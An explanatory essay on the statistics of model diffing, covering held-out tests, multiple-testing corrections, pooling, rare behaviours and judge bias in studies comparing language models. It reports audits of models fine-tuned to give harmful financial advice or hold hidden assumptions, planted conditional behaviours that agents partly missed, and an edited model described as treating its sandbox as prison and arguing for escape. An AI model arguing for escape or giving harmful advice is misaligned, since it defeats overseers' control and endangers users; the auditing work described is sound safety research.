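An AUC combines how often a difference appears with how clearly it points to one model. Elias Kempf and colleagues measure these separately in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collect two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users, use the answers to generate descriptions of how the models differ, and test the descriptions on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, a judge reads both models' answers and picks the one that better fits the description, or neither. A description's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picks an answer. Its accuracy is the share of those picks that come from the model named in the description.

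If model A refuses 20% of prompts and model B refuses 40%, independently of each other, exactly one model refuses on 44% of prompts, and on 73% of those it is B. The description "B refuses more often" therefore has a frequency of 44% and an accuracy of 73%. If both models refused 20% of the time, the frequency would still be 32%, but the accuracy would be 50%.

One of the models tested was a version of Qwen 2.5 that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, meaning that the judge saw the difference on 17 of the 500 prompts and the retrained model was the harmful one every time. A two-sided test against a 50/50 split gives a p-value of about 0.000015, but the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy extends down to 80%.

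Earlier work combined the two figures into a single score, which Kempf and colleagues show is equal to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

The harmful advice scores 0.034. The description that the same model gives shorter answers has a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, and it scores 0.73. A developer who sorted the list by this score would find the harmful advice far below the shorter answers.

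Kempf and colleagues don't run significance tests on individual descriptions, so their list mixes strong and weak evidence. Another description of the same model, about pronouns and aggressive growth strategies, also applied to 17 prompts, and the judge picked correctly on 14 of them. That gives a p-value of 0.013, which would pass a single test at 0.05 but not a Bonferroni correction for the 40 descriptions the method generates.

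The paper compares two ways of generating descriptions. In one, a language model lists the differences between the answers to each prompt, and software groups similar differences. In the other, a third model reads all the answers, and the researchers look for features of its internal activity that occur more often with one model's answers. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the first gave more general descriptions. For two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the first method produced the description that the newer release "uses tables", and the second that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables.

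The table finding is one of the few in this literature that researchers have checked without a judge. A simple text search found tables in 0.7% of the older release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. This gap is close to the judge's result, which had marked a difference in tables on 11.4% of the held-out prompts. Most of the other differences between the two releases were less clear. Average accuracy was 63% for the first method and 72% for the second, compared with over 87% for models that researchers had deliberately retrained.

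### Finding planted differences

When researchers plant a difference, they can check whether a method describes it correctly. Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular persona, such as a believer in Hinduism or a person interested in music, and left the other copy unchanged. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, testing prompts from the 35 groups that were not about that persona.

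An average of 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the held-out test, with an average AUC of 0.94. But only 65% of the groups produced a description that named the persona, as judged by another language model. The rest typically described something related but less specific. These descriptions still separated the two copies almost as well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the ones that named the persona.

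A held-out test can therefore confirm that a description distinguishes two models even when the description misses the cause of the difference. The experiment's design may have made this more likely. The persona instruction also told the model to speak directly, as if the opinions were its own, whereas the unchanged copy often replied that it was an AI without opinions. A description that mentioned only this contrast could pass the test whichever persona was used. Giving the unchanged copy the same instruction without a persona would have separated the two effects.

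The recovery rate was highest for a wish to influence the world, at 88% of groups, and lowest for opposition to LGBTQ rights, at 10%. The model rarely expressed that opposition even when told to. Ten per cent is only three or four descriptions out of 35, so labelling mistakes might account for some of them. Two of the researchers labelled 60 descriptions themselves and agreed with each other on 77%. One agreed with the language model on 83% and the other on 77%.

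Other planted differences went entirely unnoticed. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither of their methods detected this assumption. Both detected that the retrained model gave shorter and less detailed answers, but this was only a side effect of the training.

To find out why, they first confirmed that the model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. They then had a language model rate their 1,000 prompts, and only 57 seemed likely to reveal an assumption about gender. They collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the original and the retrained model. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The difference hardly appeared in the answers, so no statistical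 correction could have recovered it.

A fixed prompt bank could easily miss narrow differences between models, so an obvious remedy is to let an agent write its own prompts. Google DeepMind tried this with what it calls diffing agents. An agent sends prompts to both models, reads up to five answers per prompt from each, and decides what to try next, for at most ten rounds. The researchers ran 50 such searches for each pair of models. They found that in stories about brave professionals, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes, many of them called Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the names and the sexes. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user had mentioned self-harm.

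But the agents also missed the assumption about gender in the same Gemma model, and they too reported shorter answers and plainer formatting. The researchers say this is because the retrained model differs from the original in so many more noticeable ways that an agent has little reason to look further. This is plausible, but a developer who retrains a model for some other purpose may face the same problem, since obvious side effects can take up the whole search before it reaches a subtle one.

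The DeepMind team also planted differences that appeared only under certain conditions. For example, a model might answer in French when the prompt was shorter than 30 words, or avoid the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. A finding earned half its score for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the condition. The agents were much better at identifying the behaviour. In one case, a model changed how it indented Python code when the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent reported the change in indentation but not the animal condition.

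Leaving the condition out of a description can make a confirmation run misleading. If the holdout contained only coding prompts about animals, the description would pass, and the developer would wrongly expect the change in all code. If it contained only ordinary coding prompts, the description would fail, and the developer might dismiss a real difference. The holdout needs prompts both with and without the suspected condition.

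When the planted behaviours were subtle, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, agents that could compare the two models almost always did better than agents that saw only the altered one.

### How much the largest effects shrink

Few of these studies report the size of each difference in both the screen and the holdout. Repantis and colleagues do, although they audited the errors of a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In their main experiment, the model answered 160 questions by finding a project's code in a document full of tables. Some questions required one table lookup and others required three. The researchers defined ten yes/no properties of the questions and, for each property, compared the error rates on questions that had it and questions that didn't.

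Their procedure, JANUS, uses decoys to set the threshold for the screen. A decoy is a real property with its yes/no labels shuffled across the questions, so any gap in error rates that it shows is due to chance. If there are L real properties and K decoys, and R real properties and D decoys show a gap above some threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) × D / R.

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. The reasoning is the same as for BH, except that the share of decoys above the threshold replaces the p-value cutoff. JANUS screens on half of the questions and applies the 10-point holdout check described earlier to the other half.

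Six properties passed both stages.

| Property of the question | Gap in error rate, screen | Gap in error rate, holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | +67 | +48 |
| Three lookups, indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Three lookups, indirect question, confusing names | +44 | +34 |
| Three lookups, confusing names | +27 | +42 |
| Three lookups, tables written as running text | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | −25 | −30 |

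The three largest gaps shrank by about a quarter on average, and the three smallest grew. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Five of the six properties involve the same three lookups, so they are nearly one finding. With only 80 questions in each half, the largest gap could also easily shift by 12 points between the halves by chance.

BH at 10% picked the same six properties, so the decoys had no advantage here. The researchers had built the extra lookups into the task as a difficulty, and finding them shows that the procedure can detect a very large effect.

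JANUS tested 7 properties on 150 questions from MuSiQue and 41 properties on 115 questions from LongBench v2, both public benchmarks, and none passed the screen. A separate analysis of LongBench with a looser threshold shows what a less careful audit might have reported. In the screen, the model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with a high density of names and similar phrases (p = 0.008). After a BH adjustment for the 34 properties in that analysis, the p-value was 0.28, and on the holdout the gap was 5 points. SliceLine, a tool that searches combinations of properties for high error rates, found a group of LongBench questions on which the model failed 93% of the time, compared with 51% overall.

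The audits with empty results were too small to rule out a pattern in the model's errors. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same size, each with one real pattern. When the true gap was 15 points, JANUS confirmed it in 9% of audits the size of the code-finding task, 10% for MuSiQue and 4% for LongBench. For JANUS to confirm the pattern in 80% of audits, the gap had to be about 36 points for the first two tasks and 46 for LongBench. Audits of these sizes would usually have missed a difference like the 20-point gap in refusals.

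### Searching where there is nothing to find

Comparing a model with itself is a direct test for false findings, because any difference a method reports must be false. The DeepMind team ran its agents on pairs of identical models. It describes the false positive rate as generally low and expects that more work could reduce it. The team instructed the agents to assume that the models were the same until they had strong evidence against it, and to be wary of small samples. These instructions may have helped, but the same agent still proposed each difference, chose the prompts to test it with and decided when the evidence was good enough.

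The team expects that using separate agents to propose and check findings would substantially reduce false ones. In the DISCO experiments, false discoveries fell once proposals had to pass a separate test, which supports this. A second agent helps most if it receives a fixed hypothesis and a fixed test.

The audits that Repantis and colleagues simulated by shuffling the errors also contained no real patterns. The table shows how often JANUS reported a false pattern across 50,000 of these audits per task.

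| Audit | JANUS reports a false pattern in the screen | And confirms it on the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Code-finding task | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The confirmed rates are all higher than the rate of about 1.5% for BH with the same holdout check. The high rate for LongBench comes mainly from having too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a property with the largest gap always passes, because no decoy exceeds it and the estimated false share is therefore zero. If all 141 gaps were independent and due to chance, the largest would belong to a real property 41/141, or 29%, of the time. The simulated rate of 23% is somewhat lower, as expected when properties overlap. With 1,000 decoys, the rates fell to 9.8% in the screen and 3.7% after the holdout.

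Pope and colleagues rely on the unlearning result instead. No description passed on the 135 groups about personality and values, which they take as a sign that their method doesn't invent differences. Three runs with no findings are weak evidence on their own, because a method that produced false findings in 30% of runs would still produce none in three runs about a third of the time. The AUCs are more convincing. GPT-5 wrote a description for every group, whether or not there was a difference to describe, and these descriptions had an average AUC of 0.50 on held-out answers, which is what guessing would give. A developer who read the descriptions without testing them would have had 135 specific accounts of how unlearning changed the model's values, with no support in the held-out answers.

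Tests on identical models and tests with planted differences measure separate abilities. An agent that never reports a difference would do perfectly on identical models but find none of the planted differences. An agent could also pass the tests on identical models yet describe real differences wrongly, as the one that overlooked the animals did.

### What "validated" means in each study

The studies use words such as "validated", "confirmed" and "accepted" for quite different achievements.

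| Study | What a finding has to do | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Fit one collection more often than the other, according to crowd workers who rate held-out samples | The cause of the difference |
| Pope and colleagues | Help a judge tell which model wrote held-out answers, after BH at 5% | Parts of the description, and its cause |
| Repantis and colleagues | Pass the decoy threshold, then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on the holdout | The gap on the holdout may be due to chance |
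| Kempf and colleagues | Agree with the judge on the data that suggested it; accuracy and frequency then come from held-out prompts | A held-out accuracy above 50% may be due to chance |
| Google DeepMind | Convince the agent that proposed it, after further prompts | The agent may have stopped at a lucky result |

Of the three studies that compared language models to find behavioural changes, only the one by Pope and colleagues routinely reports confirmed differences in the sense used here. The harmful advice that Kempf and colleagues found would also easily pass a corrected held-out test. The DeepMind findings are discovered differences, some of which the researchers spot-checked.

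Pope and colleagues tested each description as a whole, so a confirmed description may still include inaccurate claims. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in up to 100 words, and one accurate clause may be enough for the judge to tell the models apart. For prompts about narcissism, the full description of the distilled model had an AUC of 0.90, while a shorter summary of that description had an AUC of 0.75. The method also produces a list of general themes for people to read. Pope and colleagues did not test these themes on held-out answers, but they suggest doing so in future work.

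One of the themes for knowledge editing is "ethical drift", in which the edited model more often endorses dominance and justifies harm. Part of the support is a description of the edited model as treating a sandbox (a restricted environment for running an AI system) as imprisonment and more often arguing for escape. That description passed with an AUC of 0.58 on prompts about sandboxes and scored 0.49 on other prompts. It shows a faint difference in how the two versions discuss sandboxes. A researcher would need a separate test on new prompts to claim that editing ten facts made the model more willing to escape.

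## When do correction and confirmation mislead?

A correction for multiple testing makes a list of differences more reliable by dropping the less certain ones, some of which are real. A confirmation run removes errors that vary by chance from run to run, but an error that recurs in every run can pass it as easily as a real difference.

### The case against correcting

The best-known argument against correction is the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argues that routine correction relies on a "universal null hypothesis", which makes chance the first explanation for whatever a study observes. He thinks this undermines empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. He compares correction to an insurance policy against wrongly rejecting a null hypothesis, one that makes researchers miss real effects. He would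 rather scientists follow up leads that may turn out to be wrong. He also points out that each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of rejecting it, however many tests a researcher runs.

Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that it is inconsistent to correct for every test and then draw conclusions only about individual cues. A researcher who claims that two models differ on at least one of 1,000 cues needs a correction, because any of the 1,000 tests could produce a false positive. But the claim that B refuses more deadline prompts than A depends on a single test, and the other 999 don't change its error rate.

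Rubin is right about the error rate of each test. In the running example, the uncorrected screen flags 5% of the cues that make no difference, however many cues it tests. But someone reading the list of flagged cues wants to know what share of them make no difference, and that is 60%. Rubin's argument works best for a cue that the researcher singled out before seeing any results.

*Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives an example from a cancer drug study with ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for an index of how well patients could function, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If the researchers had named this index as their main interest in advance, it would have needed no correction. Another team that studied only this index could also claim a significant result from the same data. Whether the result counts as significant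 therefore depends on the researchers' intentions as well as on the data.

In *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, Frane (2020) replies that a correction doesn't assume that chance explains everything. Testing just two true null hypotheses instead of one raises the probability of at least one false positive from 5% to nearly 10%. He adds that researchers should gain power by collecting more data, not by tolerating more false positives. Collecting more data is easier with language models than with patients.

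Frane also quotes a later remark by Rothman that corrections make more sense for studies of psychic phenomena than for studies of drugs, where real effects are to be expected. Frane objects that a correction depends on the number of tests, not on how plausible the effects are. But plausibility does matter if the concern is the share of findings that are false. Without a correction, 60% of the findings are false when 40 of the 1,000 cues matter, but only 20% are false when 200 do. Researchers can expect many real differences between two unrelated models, so they need a correction less in that case than when they compare a model with a lightly retrained version of itself.

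A loose screen followed by a corrected retest gives both sides much of what they want. The researcher follows up uncertain leads, as Rothman recommends, and corrects for multiple comparisons before reporting any as confirmed.

### Pooling instead of correcting

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the null hypothesis because they rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. Two models with different weights probably differ at least slightly on most cues.

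Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which treats the true gaps on different cues as draws from one distribution. It estimates the average μ and the standard deviation τ of that distribution from all the cues together, then moves each observed gap towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. For an observed gap *y* with standard error *s*, the pooled estimate is

μ + (*y* − μ) × τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

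Suppose that on cues about time pressure, B refuses more often than A by 6 points on average, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points across cues. The table shows how pooling changes the estimates for four such cues, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Cue | Prompts | Observed gap | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a deadline | 82 | 20 (6 to 34) | 10.6 (3 to 19) |
| Contains the word "urgent" | 20 | 30 (2 to 58) | 8.6 (−1 to 18) |
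| Mentions an exam tomorrow | 328 | 12 (5 to 19) | 10.0 (4 to 16) |
| Apologises for being late | 82 | −8 (−22 to 6) | 1.4 (−7 to 9) |

The "urgent" cue has the largest observed gap but the fewest prompts, so its estimate moves the most and its interval now includes zero. The exam cue has the most prompts, and its estimate hardly moves.

Pooling also makes comparisons between cues stricter. With 82 prompts per cue, two observed gaps must differ by 3.4 standard errors to count as different under the pooled model, equivalent to a p-value cutoff of about 0.0006. The threshold would fall to 2.1 standard errors if the true gaps had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 5. The correction is therefore heavy when the cues are alike and shrinks to very little as they become clearly different.

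Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight American schools. When the true effects varied little between schools, 7% of ordinary comparisons between two schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. With partial pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. When the true effects varied twice as much, 12% of ordinary comparisons were significant, and 86% of those had the right direction. With pooling, the figures were 3% and 96%. Like a correction, pooling gives fewer but more reliable claims.

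The results depend on the assumed distribution of true gaps. A normal distribution may suit a few related cues, but it suits the running example badly because it would shrink the real gaps of 20 points to about 5. Gelman and colleagues accept that false discovery rate control may suit genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. A wide screen of two closely related models probably resembles genetics more than the eight schools example.

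A hierarchical model can also use the assumption that most gaps are zero and a few are large. In the running example, suppose 4% of cues have a gap of 20 points, with B always stricter, and the rest have none. A hierarchical model with these values built in would reduce an observed gap of 27.5 points to about 19.5 and one of 15 points to about 4.5.

In practice the researcher doesn't know these proportions. A popular choice of distribution is the "horseshoe", which is concentrated near zero with long tails. Banerjee, Castillo and Villers (2026), in *Multiple testing with the horseshoe*, point out that its estimates are never exactly zero, so the researcher still needs a rule for which differences to report. They provide one that keeps the false discovery rate close to a chosen level when there are many tests and few real effects, so pooling can be combined with false discovery rate control.

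Pooling can also hide a real exception. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) estimated an effect in nine settings. Separate analyses supported the conclusion that there was no meaningful effect in six settings and were undecided in three. After pooling, the results supported that conclusion in all nine. Pooling is reasonable if the settings are alike, but it could hide a real effect that occurs in just one of them.

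One safeguard is to fit the model with and without pooling and check which version better predicts held-out data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) chose a partially pooled model by this kind of test.

Researchers also have to decide which cues to pool. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that one test should affect the conclusion of another only when the two hypotheses are related. A gap between the models on "urgent" prompts should therefore affect conclusions about deadline prompts much more than a difference in their use of bullet points would.

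Pooling is most useful when the cues are related and the researcher wants to know how large the differences are. A correction is simpler, and usually safer, when most cues probably make no difference and the researcher needs a list of cues to follow up.

### Missed differences

False discovery rate control doesn't limit the number of real differences a screen misses. A researcher who never reports anything has a false discovery rate of zero. In the running example, BH at 10% misses about 25 of the 40 real differences.

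Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that every statistical decision implies a judgement about how harmful different errors would be. They think the Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are very unlikely and false positives do far more harm than misses. In a safety audit, a miss may be worse, because it could lead to the release of a model that gives dangerous advice, whereas a false alarm wastes some time on checking.

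The best cutoff depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false lead, as the rule from Soloff and colleagues implies. The table compares five rules in the running example, counting each false lead as one unit of loss and each miss as *c* units.

| Rule | False leads | Real differences missed | Cost, *c* = 1 | Cost, *c* = 10 | Cost, *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.05 | 36 | 36 | 360 | 3,600 |
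| BH, 10% | 1.5 | 25.5 | 27 | 257 | 2,550 |
| BH, 20% | 5 | 20 | 25 | 205 | 2,000 |
| Cutoff of 0.05 | 48 | 8 | 56 | 128 | 850 |
| Cutoff of 0.2 | 192 | 2.6 | 195 | 218 | 450 |

When a miss is ten times as bad as a false lead, making no correction is the best of these rules. When it is a hundred times as bad, even the 0.05 cutoff is too strict. These ratios apply to a screen whose results will be checked. Checking a false lead takes only 164 more answers, so a safety audit can usually use a loose cutoff. A false public accusation does far more harm than a false lead in such a screen.

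The people involved may disagree about a method's drawbacks. Greenland and Hofman advise readers to ask who gains and who loses from a recommended method. For instance, a developer in a hurry to release a model benefits from a strict correction because it leaves fewer differences to explain.

### How many answers does a rare behaviour need?

If a model shows a behaviour in 1% of its answers, the chance of not seeing it in 100 independent answers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The researcher needs 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

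The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on how common a missed behaviour could be. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent answers, its true rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The limit comes from setting the chance of never seeing the behaviour, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Answers without a single case | The rate could still be as high as |
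|---|---|
| 82 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a model answers a million requests a day, even a rate of 0.1% means a thousand cases daily.

The rule assumes independent answers. Suppose the behaviour always appears on 1% of prompts and never on the others. A test that collects ten answers to each of ten prompts would miss it 90% of the time, despite having 100 answers. When the trigger is rare, adding prompts helps much more than collecting extra answers to each one.

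Showing that two models differ in a behaviour takes more data than observing it once does. If model A never shows the behaviour, model B must show it at least six times for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If B shows it in 1% of answers, 80% power requires about 790 answers per model. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 cues, B must show it at least 16 times.

The harmful advice described in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* appeared on 3.4% of prompts. At that rate, a researcher testing 82 prompts would see at least one case 94% of the time, but six or more only about 6% of the time. A single harmful answer is therefore worth investigating with more prompts of the same kind, even if it is far from statistically significant.

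Held-out tests can't measure how much a screen missed, because they only check what it found. Researchers can measure this by planting a known difference and counting how often the screen finds it, as JANUS's simulations did for patterns in one model's errors. The result applies only to differences like the planted one. If a difference, like the Gemma model's assumption about gender, hardly appears in the answers, a larger sample of the same prompts won't make it much easier to find.

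### When the judge is wrong in the same way each time

Suppose neither model refuses any prompt with a certain cue, but the judge wrongly labels 5% of A's answers and 10% of B's as refusals, perhaps because B apologises more. The observed gap will average 5 percentage points. A larger retest is more likely to confirm this false difference. The chance is about a third with 82 new prompts and more than 99% with 1,000.

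Rubin notes that the error rate of a statistical test covers only random sampling error, not mistakes of method. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* treats the judge as a noisy measuring device and guards against its errors with hidden model names, held-out prompts and BH. These steps work well against random noise, but they don't remove a bias that depends on how each model writes, because the judge still sees the writing.

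Asking several judges helps less than it seems to if they share a bias. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports this problem for numerical estimates that language models gave for use in small regressions. Averaging repeated estimates from one model could not remove the bias they shared, however many there were. In two of the tests, estimates from another company's model correlated with the first model's at 0.985 and 0.991, about as closely as repeated estimates from a single model correlated with each other.

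The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them, then estimate the judge's error rates separately for A and B. Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% takes about 435 answers from each model. For some behaviours, a text search is easier. For example, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two Gemini releases, between which the share of answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

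### Differences created by the set-up

A developer's website may add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that a researcher using the programming interface doesn't see. Pu and colleagues measured how often answers to health questions invited the user to continue, for instance by asking for more information.

| Access | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | 70.7% | 98.7% |
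| ChatGPT website | 98.0% | 67.3% |

The newer model invited a reply far more often than the older one through the interface, but far less often on the website. A researcher could confirm either result many times without discovering the other. GPT-5.4 also had web search and extended reasoning switched on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model itself. To isolate it, both models should have the same system prompt, temperature, tools and length limit. Running one model under both set-ups shows how large a gap the set-up alone produces.

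Answer length can also create differences, because a longer answer is more likely to contain any given feature. If every sentence has a 5% chance of containing a disclaimer, 40% of ten-sentence answers will contain at least one, compared with 64% of twenty-sentence answers. Real gaps in length can be much larger, as with the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, which averaged 68 tokens per answer while the original averaged 496.

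Researchers can check whether answer length explains a gap in disclaimers by also reporting the rate per sentence or per 100 words. If the gap disappears, length explains it. The gap may still matter, since users of the wordier model see more disclaimers, but it doesn't show that the model is more cautious. Comparing only answers of similar length is riskier, because those answers may be unusual for one of the models.

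Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that providers sometimes change a model within weeks. This can happen between the screen and the retest, or between the runs on A and B. Pu and colleagues collected their main data in three weeks of April 2026, after one documented update and before the release of a successor. Researchers can send requests to A and B in random order over the same period and record the dates and version names. They can also repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end to check whether either model has changed. The judge needs the same check if it runs on somebody else's servers.

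Prompts built from one template are another source of repeatable error. If all the deadline prompts read "I need this by Friday, so please…", B may be reacting to that phrase rather than to the deadline, and new prompts from the same template will confirm the difference. Rewording the prompts may not be enough. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, errors were as strongly correlated across paraphrases of a prompt as across repeats of the same wording. A better test is to write several quite different templates, hold out some of them entirely and report the gap for each template.

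*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups the prompts in an existing bank by similar meaning and assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every prompt in a group, so eighty near-copies count as one kind of prompt.

### Real differences that don't matter, or have another cause

A large retest can confirm differences too small to matter unless the researcher has set a minimum difference in advance. That minimum should depend on the harm the behaviour could do. A rise in refusals from 20% to 22% of responses may be a minor nuisance, while a rise from zero to 0.1% in responses that give instructions for making weapons could be a reason not to release the model.

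A confirmed difference can also be explained wrongly. In one case, descriptions of a planted persona passed a held-out test without naming the persona. Suppose the researcher confirms that A refuses 20% of deadline prompts and B refuses 40%. When they remove the deadline from each prompt and change nothing else, A still refuses 20% and B refuses 37%. The deadline therefore accounts for only 3 of the 20 points, and the rest comes from something else about these prompts. Estimating those 3 points precisely would take far more than 82 prompts, because the estimate combines chance errors from four refusal rates.

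### Results that hold only for the prompts sampled

If a screen and a holdout are drawn from the same prompt bank, both will lack the kinds of prompts the bank lacks and reflect its proportions of the rest. Suppose half of the deadline prompts are students' requests for essays, which B refuses 40 percentage points more often than A, and the models don't differ on the other half. The screen finds an average difference of 20 points, and the holdout confirms it. In a product where these requests make up only 5% of deadline prompts, the average difference would be 2 points.

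Researchers can guard against this by reporting the gap for each main kind of prompt and weighting each kind by how common it is in the intended use. A company can estimate those proportions from its own records, but outside auditors often have to guess.

Weighting can't help with uses that the bank leaves out. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* drew its prompts from real chatbot conversations on many topics, and notes that such a collection may miss differences in specialised fields. Pu and colleagues sent single questions in new conversations, without memory, medical records or personal settings. Regular users often have some of these, and the answers they get could differ in ways that no retest on the same 50 questions would show.
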